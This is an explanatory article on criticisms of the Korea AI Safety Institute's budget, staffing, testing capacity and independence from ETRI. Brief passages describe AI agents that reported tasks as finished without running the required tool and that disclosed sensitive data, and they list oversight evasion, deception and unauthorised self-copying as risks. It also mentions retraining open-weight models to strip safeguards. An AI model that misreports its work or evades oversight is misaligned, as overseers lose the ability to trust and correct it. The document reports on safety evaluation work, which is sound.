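# Criticisms of the Korea AI Safety Institute's budget, staffing and independence

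## What the institute is and how it came to be part of ETRI

The Korea AI Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소) is the South Korean state body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to reduce the danger. English-language newspapers in Korea often call it the "AI Safety Research Institute". It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul, and its first director, Kim Myung-joo, still runs it. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT, which sets Korean AI policy.

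In *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, a short description of itself on the web, the Korea AI Safety Institute says it aims to evaluate the risks of AI models and find ways to prevent them. It also aims to help Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad. The institute has had both aims since its founding, and some of the later criticism concerns how well they fit together.

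### What a safety institute does

Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first AI safety institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. According to 유, 노 and colleagues at Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, the three countries agreed to develop a framework for testing the safety of advanced AI, exchange information and staff, and work on common standards. The case for such an institute is that a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to release it, and a government that wants to judge the danger for itself needs people who can test the model.

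In an October 2025 interview with Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, Kim said that safety institutes were turning from theoretical threats towards security risks such as malicious use. By then, Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The institute's central activity is safety evaluation, which means running a model to find out which dangerous things it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) describes a British example. OpenAI gave the British institute its latest model before release, and testers gave the model ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 stages. It completed the attack in two of them, and an attacker who can run the model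 again needs only one success. The testers estimated that the same job would take a human security expert about 20 hours.

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* page gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level. A model could help somebody develop, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by getting around its safety mechanisms, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In an account of a visit to the institute, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* lists cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of AI agents as the areas in which the institute tests Korean and foreign models.

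AI agents, which run programs and use outside services instead of only answering questions, have made the work harder. Kim explained why to ZDNet Korea in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). A fixed list of questions reveals little about what an agent will do, so testers have to put it in a virtual environment, give it tools and watch it until the task ends. For cyberattacks, they follow the model as it finds a weakness, gets into a system and reaches its goal, instead of setting it separate security puzzles as older tests did. Each evaluation takes more computing power and money because the tasks are longer and have to be repeated.

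In the first half of 2026, the institute and its Singaporean counterpart tested whether AI agents leak data. 이 (2026) summarises the results in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. Agents following ordinary instructions sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information when they should not have. Agents that did the task well did not always handle the data safely. Some agents also reported a task as finished without running the tool it required. The published report identifies the models only by letters.

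Korea has a reason to do its own testing even when foreign institutes have tested the same model. Kim told 김 that a model's safety results can differ depending on whether it is tested in English or Korean, so a good score abroad does not establish how the model will behave for Korean users.

Much of the argument about the institute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so an institute that could test the frontier models of 2024 may be unable to test today's.

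### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

The institute grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which Korea and Britain co-hosted as a follow-up to the earlier British summit. President Yoon Suk-yeol made the first public promise of an institute in his opening remarks on 21 May. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*, an official in his office said the government wanted a national research institution by the end of the year and was still discussing where to put it, how to set it up and how to fund it.

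A day later, at a press briefing after the summit's ministerial session on 22 May, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced that the institute would open at ETRI (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). The government may have chosen the site overnight, but it seems more likely that the official was not yet free to name it.

On 18 October 2024, the science ministry presented a fuller plan to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister. Ministry officials had studied the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, and had worked out the details with an advisory committee and a preparatory committee. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the institute would be a new organisation inside ETRI, on the fourth floor of the Pangyo Global R&D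 Center, with three research divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology. It would start with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan, and add about 20 people later. The plan was meant to improve scientific understanding of AI safety, improve safety policy, and help Korean AI companies make their products safe.

On 12 November the ministry appointed Kim, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as director. He trained in computer engineering and became known for his work in AI ethics, heading an international association and chairing a policy forum. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* gives his term as three years, to 11 November 2027.

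The institute opened fifteen days later. At the ceremony, Kim said it would support Korean AI companies by reducing the risks that hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*). He also told reporters that, at a meeting of the international network of safety institutes in San Francisco the week before, he had talked with European officials about how Korean firms might obtain exemptions from European AI rules. That is an unusual subject for the head of a new safety body to raise on its first day, though it is consistent with the third goal of the October plan.

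At the same ceremony, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed an agreement to work with the institute on safety research, policy and evaluation. The consortium's plans include developing and testing safety frameworks together, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. The members include Naver, KT and Kakao, whose Kanana model the institute has since evaluated.

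### ETRI and the institute's sections

ETRI is one of Korea's government-funded research institutes, with its headquarters in Daejeon. Most of its money comes from the state, as a yearly contribution and as funding for particular research projects. AI safety is a small part of its work. Its organisation page lists two laboratories for artificial intelligence and others for ground and space telecommunications, the metaverse, "digital convergence" and technology strategy. The page also lists three regional research divisions, a division for bringing ETRI's technology to market, and the AI Safety Institute. The institute's *AISI Career* page sends job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

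The chart on the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page shows a director, a support section and three sections that do the substantive work.

The AI Safety Policy and International Collaboration Section has the longest list of duties. It studies how other countries govern AI, contributes to Korean policy and deals with safety institutes abroad. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page lists further duties, any one of which could occupy a small team: advising companies on certification and on complying with foreign rules, collecting information about AI accidents, looking for weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure, and assessing how AI will affect the economy, employment and the environment.

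The AI Safety Framework Section is responsible for evaluation. It decides which risks deserve attention, develops indicators and methods for measuring them, builds the datasets and software for testing, and runs the tests. Some Korean press reports in 2026 mention a separate evaluation office, but the organisation chart doesn't show one. The chart is undated, so it may predate a reorganisation. The October 2024 plan included an evaluation division, and the Framework Section appears to be that division renamed.

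The AI Safety Research Section does longer-term technical work. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Research* page, the section studies how to reduce bias, explain how AI systems reach their decisions, detect deepfakes and defend against cyberattacks. It also works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values.

Only one of the institute's three sections is responsible for testing models, and that section also does other work. When a headline compares the institute's total staff with a foreign institute's, the Korean figure therefore includes people whose job isn't testing models. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* page lists eleven tasks, three of which directly concern evaluation.

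The institute's duties are still growing. Kim told 김 in November 2026 that the institute hopes to open a website early in 2027 where members of the public can report harm from AI. The institute would give them information or pass the case to the responsible agency. Earlier that month, the ministry and the institute had recruited 80 volunteers to report AI errors and dangers, and the institute has to verify their reports. Kim has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could run risky tests without endangering other systems. He does not think the institute can carry out every evaluation itself, and wants specialist private firms to take over evaluations in particular fields.

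The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models from January 2025 to April 2026, or two to three a month. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the kinds of test, but hardly any results. 이 thinks this caution about publishing is a large part of why people had begun to question what the institute does. In June, Kim promised to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company concerned refuses.

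### What it cannot do

The institute evaluates and advises, but it does not license models and cannot order a company to delay, change or withdraw one. Kim said in his conversation with 김 that the institute supplies evidence about the risks, and that companies and the government use that evidence to decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions.

The institute also has no right to see a model before release. Money Today found in August 2026 that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive and inspect models in advance. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would introduce one. Kim said that companies do not come forward just because the institute wants to test their models, and that securing access would still take diplomacy and legislation as well as better testing skills.

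Like Korea's institute, Britain's has no veto and is not a regulator, and nobody seriously calls it powerless for that reason. But a body that can only advise depends heavily on the quality of its evidence and on others' willingness to listen, so complaints about the Korean institute's testing and independence carry some weight.

Legal duties on AI companies come instead from the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, about a month after the institute opened, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes the law as an attempt both to encourage the AI industry and to manage the risks to society, with most of the emphasis on encouragement. Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 per cent of the Act concerns promoting the industry. The Act also provides for a safety institute, although one already existed.

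The law's obligations are fairly light. Companies have to label AI-generated content. Those whose systems count as "high-impact", a category that Lee considers badly defined, have to publish their plans for reducing risk and protecting users. The ministry, not the institute, decides which systems count as high-impact. Separate safety duties apply to "high-performance" systems, which the draft rules of September 2025 defined by a computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the law's closest equivalent to a definition of a frontier model. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will impose no fines for at least the first year.

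The institute faces three criticisms in Korea. The most concrete is that it has too few resources. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) reported in September 2026 that only six of the institute's staff carry out technical evaluations, and that its budget and computing power fall far short of those in Britain, the United States and Japan. The second criticism is that it lacks the capacity to test frontier models, especially before release. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reported the same day that Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, had criticised the institute's testing capacity. The third is that the institute has too little independence, because it is part of ETRI and under a ministry whose job includes promoting the Korean AI industry.

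## How its budget and staff compare with those of Britain, the United States and Japan

The institute opened with fewer staff than its founding plan called for and was still well short months later. By 2026 lawmakers were comparing it with its counterparts abroad. Its staff and budget are by far the lowest in that comparison, though how much lower depends on which staff and funding one counts.

### Staff since the opening

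The institute opened with eight people instead of the planned ten, and all eight were on secondment from ETRI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. It intended to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The newspaper was already calling the staff shortage a limitation. Britain's institute then had about 130 people and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, which helped it attract good candidates.

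*AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, by Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reports that the institute had "only 14 staff members". Bae and Kim were writing after the presidential election of June 2025 and before the AI Basic Act came into force, so the institute was still four people short of its January target at least five months after the target date. It had less than half of the planned 30, although neither the plan nor the director had set a deadline for that number.

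Bae and Kim compared the institute's staff of 14 with its long list of duties, and doubted that so few people could closely examine the dangers AI poses to defence and national security. They proposed a separate institution for those dangers, with enough resources of its own, rather than simply a bigger institute.

### Lee Jeong-heon's comparison

In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon obtained new figures from the science ministry and the institute. They cover only the evaluation office, so they do not show how much the whole institute has grown since Bae and Kim wrote. The office has seven people, as 김 reports. One deals with law and standards, and the other six run and test models.

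Lee's office also supplied figures for the other three countries. The ratios in the table are simple divisions by the Korean figures.

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Staff ratio to Korea's six | Budget, billion won | Budget ratio to Korea's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | no figure given | 1 | 8.9 | 1 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 5.7 | about 23.2 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | 5.2 | over 80 | about 9 |
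| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | no figure given | 33, or at least 17 for technical staff | about 121.6 | 13.7 |

The Korean budget of 8.9 billion won, about $6 million, is for 2026. 김's article has no figure for 2025, so it does not show whether the budget is rising. The Korean figures are probably right, because they come from the bodies that employ the staff and spend the money. The foreign figures reached the press through a lawmaker's office, so they should be treated more cautiously.

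The comparison with Britain has had the most attention. Edaily reported in its headline that Britain has 200 "AI safety evaluation" staff and Korea has six. But the 200 are the British institute's whole workforce, including policy and administrative staff, while the six are only the technical staff of one Korean office. 김 cites the British institute's published figures, which put its technical staff at more than 100. This correction alone lowers the ratio from 33 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

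Comparing Britain's 100 staff with Korea's six evaluators is probably still slightly unfair to Korea, because the six exclude the Korean institute's research section, while Britain's 100 presumably include similar researchers. Total staff is another like-for-like comparison. When the Korean institute opened, it had eight people against Britain's 130, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Using the Korean institute's 2025 staff of 14, the ratio is about 14 to 1, or smaller if the institute has grown since.

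The budgets suggest that 14 to 1 is more accurate than 33 to 1, since Britain's institute has about 14 times the budget of Korea's. Dividing each budget by total staff gives roughly 610 million won per person in Britain, 680 million in the United States and 640 million in Korea, again using the older Korean count of 14. These figures are rough, and a larger Korean staff would lower the last one. Still, they are close enough to suggest that Korea's institute is small in both staff and budget, rather than having an ordinary budget that it spends on something other than staff.

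The British advantage is larger than the budgets imply. According to Lee's office, the British institute also has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion. It would need a much bigger budget to rent that computing power at market prices. The Korean institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented.

### Japan and the United States

Japan's budget does not fit the pattern. It has more than 80 billion won for 31 people, or about 2.6 billion won each, roughly four times the British figure. 김 describes the money as "related" budget raised through a supplementary budget, which suggests that it covers more than the institute's running costs. It may also fund planned growth in staff, but even 60 people would have more than 1.3 billion won each. The nine-to-one ratio is the least reliable figure in the table, and it would be unwise to treat it as the yearly gap between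 the two institutes.

Japan's headcount is also hard to compare with Korea's. AISI Japan's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), lists six kinds of work for the institute, which dates from February 2024: advising government bodies, promoting awareness of AI safety, collecting information, writing guidelines and tools, working with other countries on international standards, and technical work on evaluation and security. The 31 staff are therefore unlikely all to be evaluators, and the number comparable to Korea's six could be much lower. However, the institute plans to grow to 60 staff within a year and 200 in the long run. The long-run figure would match the present size of Britain's institute, whatever the mix of jobs.

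CAISI, the American counterpart, has 34 staff and 2.6 times the Korean institute's budget, but the US economy is more than fifteen times the size of Korea's. Relative to national income, Korea spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does. Britain's economy is about twice the size of Korea's, so Britain spends about seven times as much as Korea relative to national income.

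The right comparison depends on the complaint. Adjusting for the size of the economy makes sense if the complaint is that the Korean government makes too little effort, and on that measure Korea does badly against Britain but not against the United States. Lee's complaint is mostly that the institute cannot do the work. The unadjusted numbers are the right ones for judging that, because running a long test on a large model costs about the same in Pangyo as in London.

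Korea also trails when only the staff who test models are counted. Even if only half of CAISI's 34 people do this work, a deliberately low guess, CAISI has nearly three times as many evaluators as the Korean institute, and it plans to more than double its staff. A team of six also has little room for specialists. Kim Myung-joo told 김 in November that testing whether a model helps somebody make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. He proposes handing such tests to private firms, which would reduce the work for the institute's own staff, though somebody there would still have to judge whether the firms had done it well.

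### The answers so far

In the comments 김 reports from a telephone conversation in September, Kim did not dispute the numbers. He said that Britain was furthest ahead in evaluation technology and that Korea was building up its capacity to catch up.

Lee raised the matter again on 20 October, during the science committee's parliamentary audit at the university KAIST. In these yearly audits, the National Assembly questions public bodies. According to 정 (2026), in *[2026 국감] '더도 말고 덜도 말고 딱 알맞은⋯' 정책 찾아야*, Lee said that AI policy needed a "Goldilocks" balance between promotion and safety, and he asked for more staff at the institute. He again compared six people with Britain's 200, three weeks after 김 had published the figure for British technical staff. 정 records ministry officials answering other members' questions about antivirus software and research funding, but no answer to Lee about the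 institute.

Lee belongs to the president's party, the Democratic Party. So does Lee Ju-hee, another member of the committee, who had criticised the government's spending on AI safety two weeks earlier. It would therefore be hard to attribute their complaints to ordinary opposition politics.

### One won in 225

Lee Ju-hee's figures, reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), concern the ministry's draft AI budget for 2027. Of 9.43 trillion won, the ministry planned to spend 6.149 trillion on performance and infrastructure, which covers model development, computing and data. Safety and trust would get 27.4 billion won, or 0.3 per cent of the total, which is 1 won for every 224 spent on performance and infrastructure.

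The safety budget line covers more than the institute. It includes evaluation and verification, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), measures against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact. Quoting 27.4 billion won as the institute's budget overstates it, probably by a factor of two or more.

The article's growth rates also allow a rough estimate of the ministry's spending in 2026. Safety spending is due to rise by 36 per cent from about 20 billion won this year, and performance and infrastructure spending by 116 per cent from about 2.85 trillion won. The ministry is spending about 141 times as much on performance and infrastructure as on safety, up from 36 times in 2024. In 2023 it had no budget classed as safety and trust. The institute's 8.9 billion won seems likely to come entirely from the safety budget, and would be a little under half of it.

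Safety spending has been growing fairly fast, but the ratio has worsened because the spending it is compared with has grown much faster. A good part of that growth is a single project. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the ministry set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 processors in the class of Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin generation. Without that purchase, the ratio for 2027 would be about 84 to 1. That is still lopsided, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much the government cares about safety, since removing one item cuts it by more than half.

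It is also debatable what belongs in the safety line. According to 서, the draft funds AI models specialised in security and technology that detects and resists AI-driven hacking, and it lists both under advanced models and technology. Some people would call that AI safety. If the ministry counts it as performance spending, 27.4 billion won understates what it spends on countering the dangers of AI, though the additional money may not reach the people who test models.

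The safety spending is easier to judge against other items in the same draft budget. The ministry planned to spend 25 billion won on one training programme for generative AI specialists, nearly as much as on all safety and trust work. A project to give the whole population access to Korean chatbots and agents was to get 250 billion won, about 28 times the institute's 2026 budget. When the vice minister presented the draft, he described its core philosophy as a leap towards an "irreplaceable Korea" through AI data centres, physical AI, a Korean AI model and technologies such as fusion and quantum computing, a list that did not include safety.

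### What the Assembly passed

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It gave the Ministry of Science and ICT 29.729 trillion won, 81.5 billion more than the government had requested (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). AI's part of that stayed at about 9.4 trillion won, the amount the government had proposed in September (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*), even after an autumn of complaints about safety.

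Totals of this size do not show whether the institute got more money. A sum rounded to the nearest 100 billion won would be the same if the institute's budget had doubled or been cut to zero. The ministry's AI total was 9.4211 trillion won in 서's report of the draft and 9.4308 trillion in Lee Ju-hee's figures a month later. The difference of 9.7 billion won is larger than the institute's budget for 2026. Government-funded research institutes, the group to which ETRI belongs, will get 3.2 trillion won, up from 2.6 trillion, but this does not show how much ETRI will get or how much of that will go to the institute.

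If the institute's budget grew at the same rate as the proposed safety budget line, it would have about 12 billion won in 2027, about half of what the United States spends now and a tenth of what Britain spends. This figure is an illustration, and the actual budget could be higher or lower.

Matching the American or British institute's budget would cost the government little relative to its own AI budget. The 14.3 billion won gap with CAISI is about 0.15 per cent of the ministry's AI spending for 2027, and the gap with Britain is about 1.2 per cent. A government that can find 3.85 trillion won for processors could close both gaps, so the institute's small budget is hard to blame on a lack of money.

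Finding the people may be harder. At the top British salary reported in 2024, a staff of 30 would cost 6 billion won a year, two-thirds of the institute's present budget, before any spending on computing. Lee Jeong-heon also thinks being part of ETRI makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists. Park Ji-hwan, who heads the company ThinkforBL, told Kim that Korea has state programmes to train people in AI, semiconductors and security, but none with a curriculum and practical exercises for testing whether AI is trustworthy. His company runs courses of that kind and would presumably benefit from such a programme. But if he is right about the gap, a larger budget would not produce many more evaluators in its first year.

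## Whether it can test the most capable models

To test a frontier model, an institute usually needs the developer's permission. It also needs machines, people to design and run the tests, and a place where a test can go wrong without hurting anyone. Lee Jeong-heon's complaint is mostly about people and machines. In November, Kim Myung-joo said access was the problem still to solve, and he is probably right about the most capable models.

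### Access to the models

Nobody needs special permission to test a model that is already on sale, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Before release, only the developer has the model. An ordinary customer's account has the safeguards switched on, so if the model doesn't help with a cyberattack, the tester can't easily tell whether it was unable to or refused.

김 reports that the big AI companies give Britain's institute their latest models before release, and that in October 2026 its researchers were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. In May, Microsoft signed agreements with both the British institute and CAISI to study the dangerous abilities and safeguards of its frontier models.

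Korea has no equivalent. The 42 models its institute had evaluated were already released, according to the ministry's figures in Money Today, and in August the newspaper found no Korean model that the government had evaluated before launch. So foreign companies' reluctance can't be the whole explanation. The ministry funds some of the Korean models and could presumably require early testing in return.

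The institute has no such leverage over foreign developers, so to test their models it depends on the diplomacy and new rules that Kim called for in his November interview with 김.

Korea signed three agreements with leading developers in the first half of 2026. The ministry's April agreement with Google DeepMind provides for discussions on safety frameworks and testing methods. The institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June. The two are to share methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to test OpenAI's models together for safety and false statements, using Korean-language data that the institute built. The ministry's agreement with Anthropic followed a day later and goes furthest towards testing. It includes red-teaming of autonomous agents, evaluations of safety and misuse in Korean, and rapid sharing of information about cyber threats.

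Neither 이's account nor 박's *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (2026) mentions access before release. Kim's remarks five months later would be odd if any of the three agreements had secured it. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are not normally binding. Still, they may be a reasonable start. OpenAI had signed such agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes before it signed with Korea's. Developers would otherwise have to build the Korean-language data themselves, so offering it should improve the institute's chance of early access.

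The agreement with OpenAI may also help the government with the more basic task of checking whether a model has reached the computing threshold in the AI Basic Act. 박 points out that this requires the companies' cooperation. In June, 박 wrote that no model yet fell under the duties that apply from that threshold, but the government would find it hard to confirm this without the developers' own numbers.

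Governments can close off access too. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned that American export controls on frontier models, like those on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, could return at any time. Such controls could deny the institute even the access a customer has. Ha says Korea should keep the ability to build its own frontier models. That would protect Korean users, but it would not help the institute examine an American model that Koreans can't use and that might still harm them.

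### Machines to run them

The institute has five GPU servers, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Each server holds several of the processors needed to run large AI models. 김 reports that Lee's office considers this too few to adequately test models with trillions of parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a machine has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a useful speed.

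Some arithmetic gives a rough check on the claim. The type of server is an assumption here, since 김 gives only the number. A common type has eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in all. Developers often store each parameter in 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up

10<sup>12</sup> × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, and 2,000 ÷ 640 ≈ 3.1.

The institute would have to join four servers, because three are too few. That would leave 560 gigabytes for working memory, which holds the text of each session and grows with the length of the task.

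By this count, five servers are just enough for one copy of the model. But the institute owns only three of them, which together have 1,920 gigabytes, 80 fewer than the model needs. The institute would have to split the model between its own servers and rented ones, presumably in another building, and the slow connection would make long tests impractical.

The answer depends on the assumed model format and processor memory. Developers often publish very large open-weight models in a more compact form, with one byte per parameter or less, and newer processors have more memory.

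| Bytes per parameter | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Servers needed, 80 GB processors | Servers needed, 141 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 1 | 1 |

The institute could run the model on its own machines in every row but the first. So if Lee's office means that the institute can't run such a model at all, it is wrong except in that least favourable case. But the office said "adequately", and a proper test needs far more than one run. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, each repeated ten times, a run takes two hours, and the servers can manage eight runs at once. The evaluation would take 250 hours, or more than ten days without a break. These numbers are invented, but they are not excessive for tests of AI agents. The institute has averaged one evaluation every eleven or twelve days, so a single test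 of this kind would take nearly all the time it has had for each model.

Lee's office also said that the servers are not enough for models without safeguards. This claim is harder to follow, because removing a model's safeguards does not make it larger. The office may have been thinking of the computing needed to remove them. To find out what a criminal could do with an open-weight model, testers may have to retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Retraining all of a model takes very roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would require 25 servers of the assumed type. Other methods change only a small part of the model and need much less memory.

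All of this applies to open-weight models. Closed models, which include most of the strongest ones, run on machines that the developer owns or rents. The tester sends instructions over the internet, pays for use, and needs only fairly ordinary computers to run the simulated networks that the model attacks. The shortage of GPU servers therefore does not explain why the institute doesn't test closed models before release.

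Open-weight models are important in their own right because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. In July 2026, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to 김, CAISI tested whether the model could support cyberattacks, what biological risks it posed and whether users could get around its safeguards. Z.ai has usually published the files of its GLM models, so CAISI probably didn't need the company's permission. Korea's institute could do the same kind of work without diplomacy, and Lee's criticism of its computing power applies most strongly to this work.

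Britain's institute avoids this problem because it has priority access to national computing resources. Korea could copy that arrangement fairly cheaply. Five servers of the assumed type contain 40 processors, and the ministry plans to buy 10,000 new ones in 2027. If it reserved one per cent of those for safety evaluation, the institute would have 100 more, each much faster than the ones it probably has now.

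### People and methods

The institute does not have to invent all its tests, because it belongs to an international network of safety institutes that runs joint tests to find the best ways of evaluating AI systems. Slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute list two tools for this work, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, which anyone can download. The network used a Llama 3 model from Meta for the first round. That was a sensible choice for comparing methods, because the model is open-weight and every institute could run it, but it gave the Korean institute no practice in getting access to a closed model.

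Six evaluators can test many models with free tools. The institute's pace suggests that most of the 42 evaluations were runs of prepared questions rather than long attempts to find the worst a model could do. Such attempts require people who know the field, can build a realistic environment and can tell when a model failed only because the test was badly set up.

Kim said in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) that his institute has spent two years trying to catch up with Britain. The British have been testing frontier models since November 2023, a year before the Korean institute opened, and have built up methods and data through repeated testing. The gap is hard to close because evaluators learn from early access to new models, and developers are more willing to give it to experienced evaluators.

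Kim also thinks Korea needs to be able to develop frontier models as well as test them, as he told 김 in October. It isn't obvious why, since Britain's institute leads the field without building frontier models itself. Engineers who have trained large models do make good evaluators, so a stronger Korean industry might help the institute recruit, if it could compete with the industry's salaries.

His case for Korean-language testing is better, because a foreign institute has little reason to check whether safeguards hold in Korean. But Korean-language testing covers only part of a frontier evaluation. Whether a model can break into a company network depends much less on the language of the request, so British or American results would mostly hold for Korea too. If the British and American institutes shared their results in enough detail, the Korean one could reasonably concentrate on safeguards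 in Korean. OpenAI proposed in September that the institutes use their network to share evaluation results and agree on common standards.

Kim plans for the institute to pass some evaluations to specialist companies and help those companies reach an international standard. This should work for consumer services and for models that Korean companies bring in voluntarily. It would help less with frontier models, because a developer that won't show an unreleased model to a government institute is unlikely to show it to the institute's contractor.

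### A sealed test facility

If an agent escaped from a simulated network, the sealed facility that Kim has requested would stop it from attacking a real one. He told 김 that the institute would equip the facility with evaluation tools and machines for running AI.

The request fits the institute's situation fairly well, because two of its five servers belong to a private cloud company and are awkward places to test an agent that might misbehave. The facility would also add computing power, though Kim has not said how much. But an isolated facility can't test a model that runs on a developer's servers in America unless the developer agrees to install a copy there. In practice, the facility would be used to test Korean models and open-weight ones.

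Kim was still describing it as a request on 19 November, two weeks before the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget.

### What it has tested so far

The institute's best-known evaluation is of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. It worked with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, and the ministry published the results on 29 December 2025. Kanana scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models came out in 2024, so the comparison shows little about how safe Kanana was relative to models of its own time, and none of the three was a frontier model by December 2025.

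The ministry presented this as Korea's first AI safety evaluation, although the institute's list of 42 models goes back to January 2025. It was presumably the first whose results the ministry was willing to publish.

The institute has also evaluated the models of the national foundation model project, a government competition to build Korean models that can rival foreign ones. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies were the four teams in its second round. According to 서 of iNews24, teams could earn 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' judgement, with none set aside for safety. The experts may have considered safety, but a team that did badly in the institute's tests would not automatically have lost points.

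People in the industry told 이 that publishing the results would have been awkward because it would have exposed the gap between these models and those of the big foreign companies. Testing models that its own ministry backs also puts the institute in a difficult position. Nam reports growing doubts about whether anyone is evaluating the project's models properly, though the doubts seem to concern performance as much as safety.

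Kim also mentions assessments at Kakao and at the National Assembly before they put AI to use, but gives no results for the Assembly. He considers the ability to examine AI before it goes into service the institute's main achievement of its first two years. This may still be consistent with Money Today's finding that no Korean model had been evaluated before launch, because an organisation can have a system checked before adopting it even if the model inside has been on the market for months.

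The joint test with Singapore is the strongest evidence that the institute can do modern evaluations, because it found failures that a list of questions would probably have missed. The report the institute published on 15 June 2026 was practically its first with detailed figures. But the joint test was about data leaks and did not assess whether the models could carry out a cyberattack or help make a weapon.

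The institute may well have run such tests on some of the foreign models among the 42, since its evaluators' work covers hacking and biological risks. So few results have been published that outsiders can't tell how thorough any such tests were.

This is also an obstacle to Kim's most ambitious idea, which is for Korea to offer itself as a third country that could test the most important American and Chinese models. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect them. In August he told the British, who coordinate the international network for evaluation, that Korea would gladly join a system in which the institutes tested models together. He admits that becoming a third-country evaluator is only a hope until Korea has the technology and the testing capacity. Korea would also need other governments to trust its results, and they have seen very few so far.

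## What being part of ETRI means for its independence

Kim Myung-joo told 김 in September that he expects safety institutes to matter more as governments decide whether to restrict particular models, because the institutes are objective state bodies. Lee Jeong-heon doubts that Kim's institute can be such a body while it is part of ETRI. Leaving ETRI would do little to reduce the influence over the institute of the ministry, which both promotes Korean AI and oversees the people who test it, or of companies, which decide whether the institute sees a model before release.

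### Its legal status

Korean newspapers often describe the institute as affiliated with ETRI. 김 uses the word 부설, which formally means an attached research body with its own head and usually its own accounts. Reporters also use it loosely for any named unit of a larger organisation. Asia Business Daily also called the institute an affiliate in its article on the opening, but the English text is a machine-assisted translation.

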